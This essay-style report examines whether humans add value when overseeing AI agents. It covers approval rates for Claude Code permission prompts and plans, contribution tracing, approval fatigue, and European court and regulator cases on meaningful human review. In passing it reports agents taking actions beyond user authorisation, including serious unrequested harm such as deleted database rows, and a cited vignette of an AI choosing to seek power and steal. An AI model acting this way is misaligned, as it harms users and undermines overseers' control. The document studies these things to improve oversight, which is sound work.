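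To combine the lists, the researchers matched each diagnosis to a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for one disease counted as the same answer. A diagnosis received a full point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight based on each source's accuracy on other cases, then added them up. The physicians never saw the models' answers.

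All five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians, but adding one physician's answers still improved every model's accuracy, and adding more physicians improved it further. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and a physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those. Physicians therefore supplied a diagnosis that the model had missed in about 10% of all cases, taking the lowest figure in each range.

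When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom ranked the same wrong diagnosis first, whereas two models did so more often. Wrong answers from physicians and models were therefore spread across many diseases, while correct answers all named the same one. This is why a physician who is less accurate than the model can still improve the result, and why replacing her with a second model works less well than that model's accuracy suggests.

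The physicians' contribution is unusually clear here because they worked independently and a formula combined their diagnoses with the model's, so nobody had to notice the model's errors or persuade a colleague. In a real clinic, a physician who sees the model's list first might drop the diagnosis that would have corrected the model's error. The cases also came from an educational platform, which may have left out many routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in practice.

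### Chess and the shrinking contribution

Physicians improved the best language model least, so their contribution might disappear as models improve. Something similar happened in chess. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any combination of people and chess programs. Two amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov later argued that the amateurs' skill in directing the machines had outweighed the grandmasters' knowledge of chess.

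Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually makes its play worse. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the rules allow computer help, most games at the top level now end in draws. That could mean the players add little to their programs, or that both sides play so well that a small contribution can no longer change the result.

The formula for the confirmation tree shows how a contribution can shrink even though the people stay equally good. Suppose they are always right 70% of the time, and all errors are independent:

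| AI alone | AI with two people | Added value of the people |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | +8.4 points |
| 80% | 82.6% | +2.6 points |
| 90% | 86.8% | −3.2 points |
| 95% | 88.9% | −6.1 points |

The people stop helping once the AI is right about 84% of the time. Above that level, they outvote it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. In one extreme case among the ten datasets, judging whether hotel reviews were genuine, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so the formula predicts about 69% for the tree. The people would still have a lot of influence, but the group would do better without them. It could avoid the loss by letting them overrule the AI only where they have knowledge the AI lacks, if they can recognise those cases.

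Riedl and Weidmann's data fit this pattern. Since the gap between the models shrank from 32 points to 6, people added about 26 points more to Llama than to GPT-4o. In diagnosis, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that AI helped physicians most with the rarest diseases, where they did worst alone. This suggests that AI can compensate for physicians' weaknesses, but it doesn't show how much physicians still add to the AI.

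The evidence is thinner for forecasting and mathematics. Berger and colleagues list geopolitical forecasting among the fields in which AI now matches people or does better, but the closest task in their own data is predicting whether an offender will be rearrested. There the tree beat advice, but it used a simple statistical model that was right only 67% of the time. The maths in Riedl and Weidmann's data consists of exam questions. An AI that solves a research problem by itself evidently didn't need a person for that problem, but measuring how often people contribute would require mathematicians and AI systems to attempt the same set of problems separately and together.

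The meta-analyses don't yet show a steady decline either. The average shortfall of −0.35 in 2026 is compatible with the −0.23 of 2024, and the two analyses cover different tasks. The change seen in chess may come first to tasks where the answer is easy to score and the AI has all the relevant information. An analyst who can go to the hospital and talk to the night staff can learn things the AI doesn't know, an advantage chess players don't have over a program.

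### Equal scores and unscored choices

A person can change many decisions without changing the average score. Suppose the agents alone and the mixed group both get 160 of 200 decisions right. The analyst may have approved everything, or she may have reversed 40 decisions, 20 for the better and 20 for the worse. Her added value is zero either way, but in the second case 40 neighbourhoods got a different bus service because of her. Riedl and Weidmann's estimates show the same pattern in the AI's influence on people. Working with Llama turned about 25% of answers from wrong to right and about 12% from right to wrong, so 37% of answers changed for a net gain of 13 points. To measure influence, a department has to compare individual decisions as well as totals.

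A score also needs a right answer or an agreed measure of quality. The 2024 meta-analysis could include only tasks that had such a measure and that the person and the AI could each attempt alone. There is no such measure for whether the hospital's night staff matter more than the new estate's commuters. If the analyst persuades the group to put the night staff first, the line may carry fewer passengers, and a comparison based on passenger numbers will count her contribution as a loss.

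People may also want a human to decide for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as having somebody who must explain the decision and answer for it. Little research has measured the value of this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. The studies often discussed accountability but rarely tested it.

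A city could reasonably accept 76 good decisions out of 100, instead of the 80 it would get from the agents alone, if residents can question the official who made them. But this reason applies only if she made the decisions herself. If she signs the agents' proposals unread, the city gets 80 good decisions, but residents who question her will learn only what the agents wrote.

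## Records of real use and the tracing of contributions

Most people in these experiments worked on problems that researchers gave them. Usage records show what people do with AI agents in their own work, and cover far more people than any experiment. But no one deliberately varied the conditions, so the records rarely show what would have happened if a person had acted differently.

### Plans and permission prompts

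Claude Code users can approve or reject permission prompts, which are requests to run a particular command, and plans, which describe a whole piece of work in ordinary language before it begins. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans.

Users reject plans 13 times as often as they reject prompts. This suggests that many of them read the plans and have views about them, since people who approved everything without thinking would accept both equally readily. One reason for the difference may be that a plan concerns what the user wants, which she knows better than the agent does. A prompt usually shows a line of code whose effects are harder to judge, and a developer may have to answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Not every rejection is a serious objection, because users can also reject a plan to ask for a small change.

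An organisation that counts both kinds of approval together will miss this difference. Suppose the agents ask the analyst 200 times in a month whether they may open a file or run a calculation, and twice whether to adopt a plan for the bus line. If she refuses six of the small requests and approves both plans, her approval rate is 97%. If she also rejects both plans, it is 96%, although she has sent the whole project back twice.

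Anthropic concedes that the high approval rate may mean most prompts are harmless. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an automated check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, and Anthropic counts even those blocks as false alarms. If one prompt in 200 deserves a refusal, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.5% of them, and the actual users, who approve a smaller share, would look rather strict.

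The records don't show which explanation is right. The 1,053 testers let most of the planted dangerous commands through, so harmless prompts can't be the whole explanation. There is no comparable test with planted bad plans, so it is unclear whether the 39% of plans that users reject are the ones that should be rejected.

### When the prompts disappear

Users can also stop Claude Code from asking for permission. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. These are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. By June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

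Some of these rules are narrow, but others allow any program written in Python or a similar language, which in practice allows nearly everything. Anthropic's wording could mean either that about half of these users have a broad rule or that about a quarter do.

The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see. Suppose 100 sessions each contain 40 commands that would normally need approval. A quarter of the sessions skip all prompts, and in the rest, rules automatically approve half the commands. People then see 1,500 of the 4,000 commands and refuse 45, or about 1% of the total. The other 2,500 run without the user's approval, and she can interrupt the agent only if she happens to be watching.

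Writing a rule can still be a real decision, though a rule that lets the agent run any Python program involves very little judgment. A developer who lets the agent reformat code without asking has judged a whole class of actions at once, which is the anticipatory control that Baum and Laux describe.

Anthropic also looked for harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. When users approved commands by hand, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleted rows in a live database. When the automated check decided, 2.4% did. This suggests that manual approval lets more harm through, but users chose the mode themselves and a language model graded the harm. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily when the automated check is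 on, the percentage falls without any reduction in harm.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default, so future records will contain fewer human approvals. Anthropic had earlier found that the check missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. It admitted that the change is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

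### What to build and how to build it

Approvals are only part of what people do in a session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, and sorted them into planning decisions (such as which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

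The person's knowledge appears to affect the result. The model also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task and judged whether the session had succeeded. Novices succeeded with hard evidence, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. This comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value and the month. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of the others.

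The ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcripts, which is a weakness. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user, so a session that goes well may make its user look more knowledgeable than she is. The model's readings are also hard to verify because many sessions are too long and complex for people to label reliably.

Attributing a decision to the person who made it doesn't show who influenced it. In the farming-cooperative trial, someone reading a transcript could credit the analysts with choices that a coin flip had largely settled. The 70% figure may therefore overstate how much users shape their plans. It also covers only sessions in which a person and the agent take turns. Anthropic excluded runs without a person in the conversation, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's use.

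A division of labour in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how is reassuring only if the agent's choices don't also determine what gets built. In the bus line example, an agent could determine that by loading passenger counts from the school holiday.

Google DeepMind offers a simpler measure of participation. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The meaning of that figure depends on what counts as contributing. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* notes that engineers had to approve the AI-generated share of Google's code in April 2026. If engineers have to approve every change, the 88% figure can't count approval alone as a contribution, because it would then be 100%.

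The word could also cover anything from designing a feature to telling the agent to try again. An engineer who types "fix the failing test" and one who spends a day working out why the test fails would each add one change to the 88%. The other 12% doesn't measure rubber-stamping either, because an engineer may have studied those changes closely and found nothing to improve.

### Tracing a requirement to its source

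A more detailed record would show where each part of a plan came from. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, present a method called CoTrace that reconstructs this from a conversation. It treats a goal as a desired outcome, such as a plan for the bus line, together with a set of requirements. A requirement is a condition that somebody can check with a yes or no, such as "the line costs less than €2 million a year". Language models then carry out most of the work in four stages:

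1. They break each message into single actions, such as asking a question or setting a limit, and link each action to an outcome. Each action also gets a role. A "shaper" action proposes goals or conditions, an "executor" action carries out the work, and some actions do neither.
2. They list the requirements for each outcome and record who created, revised or deleted them.
3. They look for earlier actions that influenced each requirement. An action that explicitly states or changes the requirement is a direct influence and scores 4 or 5. One that only supplies context or prompts somebody else to think of it is an indirect influence and scores 1 to 3.
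4. The program adds up the scores for each speaker and each role.

In symbols, the contribution of speaker p in role ρ to requirement r is

M(p, ρ, r) = the sum of I(a → r) over all actions a by p in role ρ

where I(a → r) is the influence score of action a on the requirement.

Suppose the analyst opens by saying that the new line must cost less than €2 million a year. An agent asks whether anyone travels outside office hours, and she replies that the plan must cover the hospital's night shift. The agent then announces that, to save money, the plan must leave out stops with fewer than 50 boardings a day. The shaping scores might be:

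| Requirement | Analyst | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost below €2 million a year | 5 | 0 |
| Cover the hospital's night shift | 5 | 3 |
| Leave out stops with fewer than 50 boardings | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 8 |

The agent gets 3 points for the question that prompted her remark about the night shift, and she gets 2 for the cost limit that prompted the agent's rule. She has 12 of the 20 points for shaping, or 60%.

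The total can be misleading about who decided the outcome. If only 40 people a day board at the hospital, the agent's rule removes that stop from the plan, whatever the analyst said about the night shift. She still gets 60%, because CoTrace scores how strongly actions connect to requirements, not how much each requirement matters. Three vague hints worth 2 points each also add up to more than one decisive instruction worth 5. To measure influence on the outcome, the department would have to delete the agent's rule and run the group again.

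### What the traces show

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 conversations from a public collection of chats with commercial AI systems. The conversations covered programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the task, the AI did 96% to 99% of the execution but only 11% to 26% of the shaping. Its share of the shaping rose as the goals became more specific. It seldom set the overall outcome, but it created 33% of the individual requirements in writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis.

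This fits the pattern in Anthropic's coding sessions, although the two studies count different things. CoTrace also shows that people's own requirements often develop from earlier exchanges with the AI. In a sample of 30 requirements that users had created after some influence from the AI, 18 arose when the user reacted to a draft, a plan or other material the AI had supplied. Seeing a finished draft may help a person discover what she wants, but the draft also determines which shortcomings she notices.

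Vague instructions give the AI more to decide. In simulations where language models played both the user and the assistant, the assistant created 31% of the requirements under ordinary instructions and 70% when the simulated user gave only vague hints. The number of requirements had almost no correlation with the quality of the result. The simulations don't measure how often real people are that vague, but an analyst who asks for "something better for the estate" is probably leaving most of the plan to the agents.

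CoTrace counts only requirements that somebody states or adopts in the conversation, so it may underestimate the influence of agents that act silently. In another simulation, assistants that had to send a message before each action contributed directly to 43% of the requirements, compared with 25% for those that could act silently. In real conversations too, more autonomous agents created far fewer requirements than chatbots did. Kim and colleagues conclude that such agents take less initiative in shaping goals. But if an agent writes the limit of 50 boardings into its code without mentioning it, CoTrace does not count that contribution, even though it shapes the plan just as much as a limit the agent announces.

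The scores also depend on which model does the tracing. The default, GPT-5.2, attributed the origin of 37% of requirements to the AI's messages, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B attributed 77%. One of the researchers checked more than 100 results from each main step and agreed with over 90%. But most of the mistakes in tracing influence credited the wrong speaker, and some credited the user with shaping that the AI had done.

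### How people misjudge their own part

Ten people planned a trip with a language model, rated both sides' contributions from 1 to 5, and then rated them again after seeing CoTrace's analysis. On average, they lowered the rating of their own part in carrying out the work by 1.8 points and raised the AI's by 0.5. Nine said they had noticed something new about the collaboration. One agreed with the plan but concluded, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

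Ratings of who had shaped the goals changed less clearly. The ten people changed their ratings of the AI's part by 1.6 points on average, some up and some down, and the average rating fell by 0.4. They were often unsure how much the AI had shaped their plans, but as a group they did not underestimate it. In the farming-cooperative trial, by contrast, analysts seldom mentioned the agent when they explained choices it had influenced.

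The study is too small to settle the matter, and it had no group that reread the conversation without the scores. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have moved their ratings towards the scores they saw. The scores can also be unfair. CoTrace gave one participant no credit for carrying out the work, although they had asked for a list of ideas and chosen among them. The participant objected that the tool couldn't capture "the cognitive work of choosing between the items".

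The same problem would affect the analyst. If she spends a morning at the hospital stop, compares three drafts on paper and types "option two", the trace contains only those two words, just as it would if a colleague had typed them without reading the drafts.

### Who answers for the plan

Even with a perfect trace, people could disagree about what to do with the information. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and review how two students had used AI on an assignment. The reviewers saw broadly similar patterns of use, but one gave a student a 0 and the other kept that student's original grade of 100.

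Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that a trace can't show whether a contribution was legitimate, how much credit somebody deserves or who is responsible for harm. These questions depend on the duties of a person's role. One scientist reviewing a paper may take an objection from an AI, check it against the paper and be able to defend it, while another may submit the same objection without understanding it. The trace would show the same origin in both cases, even though only the first reviewer has made the judgment her own.

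Ye suggests that institutions identify the judgments for which a person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and correct mistakes. For the bus line, these might include the limit of 50 boardings and the decision to drop a stop. The analyst would then have to defend the limit to the hospital's night staff, even though an agent introduced it. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't guarantee that she influenced anything, because she could memorize the agent's reasons and defend a plan she would have signed whatever it said.

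Tracing may also change what people write down. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists widely used AI for drafting, summarising and translation but often hid it from colleagues, who might see it as laziness. If a trace can reduce the credit people receive, they have a reason to use a private chatbot and paste the result into the shared workspace. The trace would then attribute the AI's ideas to the person who pasted them.

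### Whether approving wears people out

If users do approve prompts without reading them, the cause might be the prompts, the people or the effects of long use of agents. Citing uneven evidence, Mitchell and colleagues blame the way developers design and deploy agents. They claim that supervising AI weakens the skills it requires and that constant requests for approval tire people out. They add that the approvals people give when tired may then train the agents to be even harder to supervise.

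For approval fatigue, they rely on Anthropic's account of its own product, a working paper, a website with no named author and a 2013 study of people supervising several unmanned vehicles. Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of prompts, but this could also mean that most prompts were harmless. The vehicle study was about boredom and distraction, which can come from having too little to do, while Claude Code's users have too many requests to answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity have described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Their descriptions show that the industry takes the problem seriously, but they don't measure it. The planted-error test is better evidence, since testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

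The claim that people lose skills rests partly on a 2025 study of doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI. It was observational, so something other than the AI might explain a decline in their performance. Another study measured brain activity and found weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This doesn't establish that they had become worse at writing, because the task could have taken less effort. Neither study tested people who supervise agents.

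Mitchell and colleagues then use research on automation to link lost skill to poor oversight. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to handle the rare, difficult cases while depriving them of practice. The reasoning is persuasive, and interviews with software developers suggest that some feel distant from the code they have to review. But in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who often used AI agents were not detectably worse at fixing hidden defects. With 36 participants, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

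The last step is the most speculative. If developers treat quick approvals as a sign of good work, training could favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries. Related research has found that people prefer AI systems that flatter them, so training on approval does carry this kind of risk. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and cite no case of tired supervisors changing an agent in this way.

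The difference in how users respond to plans and prompts supports the part of the argument about design. Claude Code's users reject two plans in five, so they are evidently still able and willing to disagree with an agent. If long use had dulled their judgment in general, they should be approving plans without scrutiny as well. The figures don't follow individuals over time, though, so a slow loss of skill could still go unnoticed.

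Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies that would make prompts more like plans. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present it as a whole, while software checks whatever needs no human judgment and people approve only consequential steps. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. An analyst who forecasts passenger numbers by hand a few times a year would stay in practice, and the department would find out how good her forecasts are.

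### A hundred minutes of research

People may also skip checking because a deadline leaves no time for it. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave three teams of four researchers 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with Claude, ChatGPT and other AI tools. A silent observer sat with each team and noted what the team did with the AI's output. Of 33 logged exchanges, the teams accepted the output in one and modified it in five. They rejected none, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27.

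A blank entry may mean only that members judged the output privately or that the observer was too busy to write the decision down. But 33 exchanges come to only 11 per team, or about one every nine minutes, so an observer could probably have recorded most decisions that a team made openly. The participants' comments also suggest that some output went unevaluated. All three teams said they had trouble absorbing what the AI produced, and two admitted that they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting".

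The output also did not become shared knowledge. Each researcher could work with an AI in a private session, and somebody then had to combine the results. Claude drafted a summary of one team's hypotheses that was full of unexplained acronyms, and other team members struggled to understand it. In another team, one member merged the contributions using their own judgment. That person may have had a great deal of influence over the paper, while the others became bystanders to parts of their own project.

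Sankaran and Banerjee had no teams without AI, so they can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the deadline. Nobody scored the quality of the papers either. A French news report, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, describes a similar bottleneck in software, where review times rose by 49% and review requests almost doubled. Longer review times could mean that people are reading more carefully or that the work is waiting in a queue.

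About half an hour in, one team responded to the problem by deciding to design its experiment without AI. When Sankaran and Banerjee asked what they would change, the teams said they wanted to work through the stages one after another instead of in parallel. Some also asked for a way to share their AI sessions with teammates, but no team wanted a stronger model.

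## Case reports from courts, companies and research

Unlike researchers, European courts and regulators often have to decide whether a person had a real part in a decision, because a company's legal duties may depend on the answer. Their rulings and guidance show what they accept as evidence.

### Why a company might add a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about individuals that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It doesn't apply to planning a bus line, which isn't a decision about an individual. But suppose the transport department also uses its agents to decide which disabled residents get a free travel pass. The department then needs a legal exception, such as the resident's explicit consent, unless an official takes a meaningful part in the decision. It therefore has a reason to add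 an official even if she contributes nothing.

Joint guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, quoted in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), warn companies that they can't avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on the score when deciding on a loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. It had argued that the banks made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

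Baum and Laux note that whether a score legally counts as a decision is a separate question from what caused the outcome. But the Court's test is close to a measure of influence, since it concerns how far the loan decision follows the score. The Court did not say how strong that dependence has to be. The high refusal rate alone doesn't prove that the score influenced bankers, but a regulator could test this by giving them invented applications that differ only in the score.

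### Two Uber employees and an interview

Four Uber drivers lost access to their accounts after the company accused them of fraud. Software had flagged them, but Uber said that people made the final decision. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this, because Uber's procedure required two employees of its risk team to agree (WageIndicator, *March 2021*). The same court ordered Ola, a similar company, to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), no Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation before.

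The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reviewed the same procedure in April 2023 and reached a different conclusion for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, explains that Uber's internal rules required the employees to examine facts beyond the software's findings. But Uber didn't show how the employees had influenced these decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that Uber had not shown that the employees' work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases where the team spoke to a driver after a warning before deciding what to do.

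Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and the court found this enough to make real human involvement plausible. An interview is reasonable evidence because it can bring in facts that the software doesn't have, such as a reason for an odd route. But it doesn't prove influence, since the interviewer may have already made up her mind, and Uber closed this driver's account too.

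The district court had relied on the procedure, while the appeal court wanted to know what the employees had done. Uber could have answered with its own records. If these had shown that the risk team cleared 20 of every 100 drivers the software flagged, the judges would at least have known that a flag didn't decide the outcome by itself. Without such figures, the ruling shows only that Uber failed to prove its employees had influence, and they may still have had some.

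A later case concerned whether any human had been involved at all. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million over suspensions for suspected fraud and over temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The French data protection regulator, CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in its statement *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber plans to appeal. The company maintains that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also points out that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. A record of who approved each of those 126 decisions should settle the dispute about permanent deactivations, though it wouldn't show how carefully that person had reviewed the case.

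### "Meaningful" involvement in the UK

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so adding a token human doesn't change its status. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. It also allows ministers to settle particular kinds of case by regulation. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes them as more permissive than the old ones because they mostly replace a general ban with safeguards.

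Parliament set a much weaker test for the intelligence services in the same statute. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who approves everything unread passes this test because she could have refused. The statute therefore requires only formal authority in the intelligence services, while most organisations must show something like real authority.

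The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has proposed more detailed criteria in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft from March. Under the draft, reviewers should assess a decision while they can still affect it, be able to influence it, and have the authority to change it. They should also understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant data. The ICO expects this for every decision about a person, so spot checks aren't enough. It also tells organisations to record how the human was involved.

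The ICO doesn't count designing or building the system as human involvement, because that happens long before anyone considers an individual case. But when software only applies a simple rule, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, the ICO treats the decision as already made by a person. The boundary may be hard to find in practice, since a scoring system can also contain many choices that people made in advance.

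One of the ICO's examples shows how much the criteria leave open. An automated clock flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, but the same description would fit a manager who had issued a warning after every flag for ten years, even when the clock was broken.

### Authority on paper

The Dutch authority's guidance covers reviewers' working conditions in more detail, including their time, authority, competence and information, the order in which they see the data, and the pressure to meet targets. It sets no minimum review time because the right amount depends on the decision. The consultation draft appeared in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* dates the published guidance to 23 July.

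A Polish case shows why a formal right to overrule an algorithm may not be enough to give people real influence. Employment offices introduced software that sorted unemployed people into profiles, which staff could correct. But the handbook contained a warning that the system recorded every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer telling staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Staff rarely corrected them. A judge who read only the rules would have concluded that the staff had authority, without seeing the low number of corrections that cast doubt on it.

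The Dutch authority suggests counting how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output, as a starting point for further investigation. It also recommends testing reviewers with planted errors, which it calls "mystery shopping". Reviewers can regularly decide some cases without the algorithm, to check whether they are still able to. The organisation can also include people the algorithm did not select in the files it sends for review.

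The last idea would work well for the travel passes. If the agents send an official only applications they suspect of fraud, she may come to assume that every applicant she reviews is dishonest. If some ordinary applications are mixed in without a label, the department can see whether she treats them differently. The authority warns that monitoring can also make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm, as it did in Poland.

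### Article 14 and its delayed start

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely.

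Companies have more time to prepare for this because an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Baum and Laux observe that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human to act as a gate. They take Article 14 of the EU AI Act to require a human to act as a switch, ready and able to intervene. Most of Article 14, however, describes what the system must enable the overseer to do. A provider can supply a stop button, clear instructions and a warning about automation bias, but it can less easily guarantee that the overseer will use them rather than approve everything.

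The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify it separately. The two-person rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under the law. Like any panel, the two reviewers offer more protection if they judge the images before seeing the system's score.

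Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check compliance. An auditor could work through a checklist, such as whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer has had training. This is cheap, but an organisation can pass without effective oversight. Researchers could instead observe overseers monitoring the system for a set period and record whether they notice errors, step in when necessary and correctly overrule bad outputs. Such a study takes money and expertise, its results may not apply in another workplace, and it may need repeating after a software update or a change of staff.

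The criteria in the various legal tests differ in how easily an organisation could measure them:

| Criterion | Possible measurement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to depart from the output | How often reviewers overrule it, and what happens to them afterwards | Few overrulings may mean that the output is good |
| Time | Minutes per decision, compared with the length of the file | An open file may be unread |
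| Competence | Planted errors, and decisions made without the AI | Planted errors may be unlike real ones |
| Information | Facts the reviewer used that the system lacked | Reviewers may not record them |
| Timing | Whether the review came before the decision took effect | A useless review can still be punctual |
| Effect on the outcome | Matched cases that differ only in the AI's output | Somebody has to construct realistic cases |

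A planted-error standard would also need a larger test than an employer might expect. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% sure that a reviewer catches more than 80% of errors. A perfect score on 14 planted errors would be just enough, because a reviewer who catches 80% of errors would get one only 4.4% of the time. But a reviewer who catches 90% would get one only 23% of the time, so the test would fail most good reviewers. A fairer test would plant many more errors and allow some misses.

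Some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. They also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards. They suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. The Dutch authority's mystery shopping would be a relatively cheap way to start.

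### A second for each claim

Time spent on a decision is usually weak evidence of rubber-stamping, but in one American case the times were short enough to be persuasive. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong of ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes a system called PxDx at the health insurer Cigna. It compared the code for a test or treatment with the codes for the patient's diagnosis and picked out claims where they didn't match. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 rejections took about ten seconds.

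Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, fairly inexpensive tests. The reviews took place after treatment, so Cigna said they did not deny anybody care, but patients could still be billed.

Even if Cigna's description is right, it doesn't show that the signing doctors took part in the decisions. Nobody can study a patient's records in 1.2 seconds. If PxDx only applied a list of approved combinations, most of the human influence came from the people who wrote the list, much as in the ICO's example of the shop and its payment cards. The doctors' signatures suggested that someone had considered each patient, which can hardly be true for most of these patients, even if the list was medically sound and many of the rejections were correct.

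### Blame without control

A person who signs off on a decision without really making it may still get the blame. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this position the *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with little control over what happened absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot switched off when the aircraft's speed sensors iced over, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice in because automation usually did the flying.

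Chiodo and colleagues use the idea to argue that a human in the loop can end up protecting a faulty AI, which stays in use because the human has taken responsibility. The Dutch authority advises organisations not to leave responsibility with individual reviewers, and not to punish them merely for making a mistake. Otherwise, reviewers may find it safest to agree with the algorithm.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people divide blame between a human and an AI. Participants read an invented story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user tells it to make money by hacking. In another, the user only asks it to make money, and the AI chooses the method. In a third, the AI has been talking to the user but decides by itself to seek power and steal. About 160 people each read one version and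 rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100:

| Version | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chooses goal and method | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User chooses goal, AI chooses method | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
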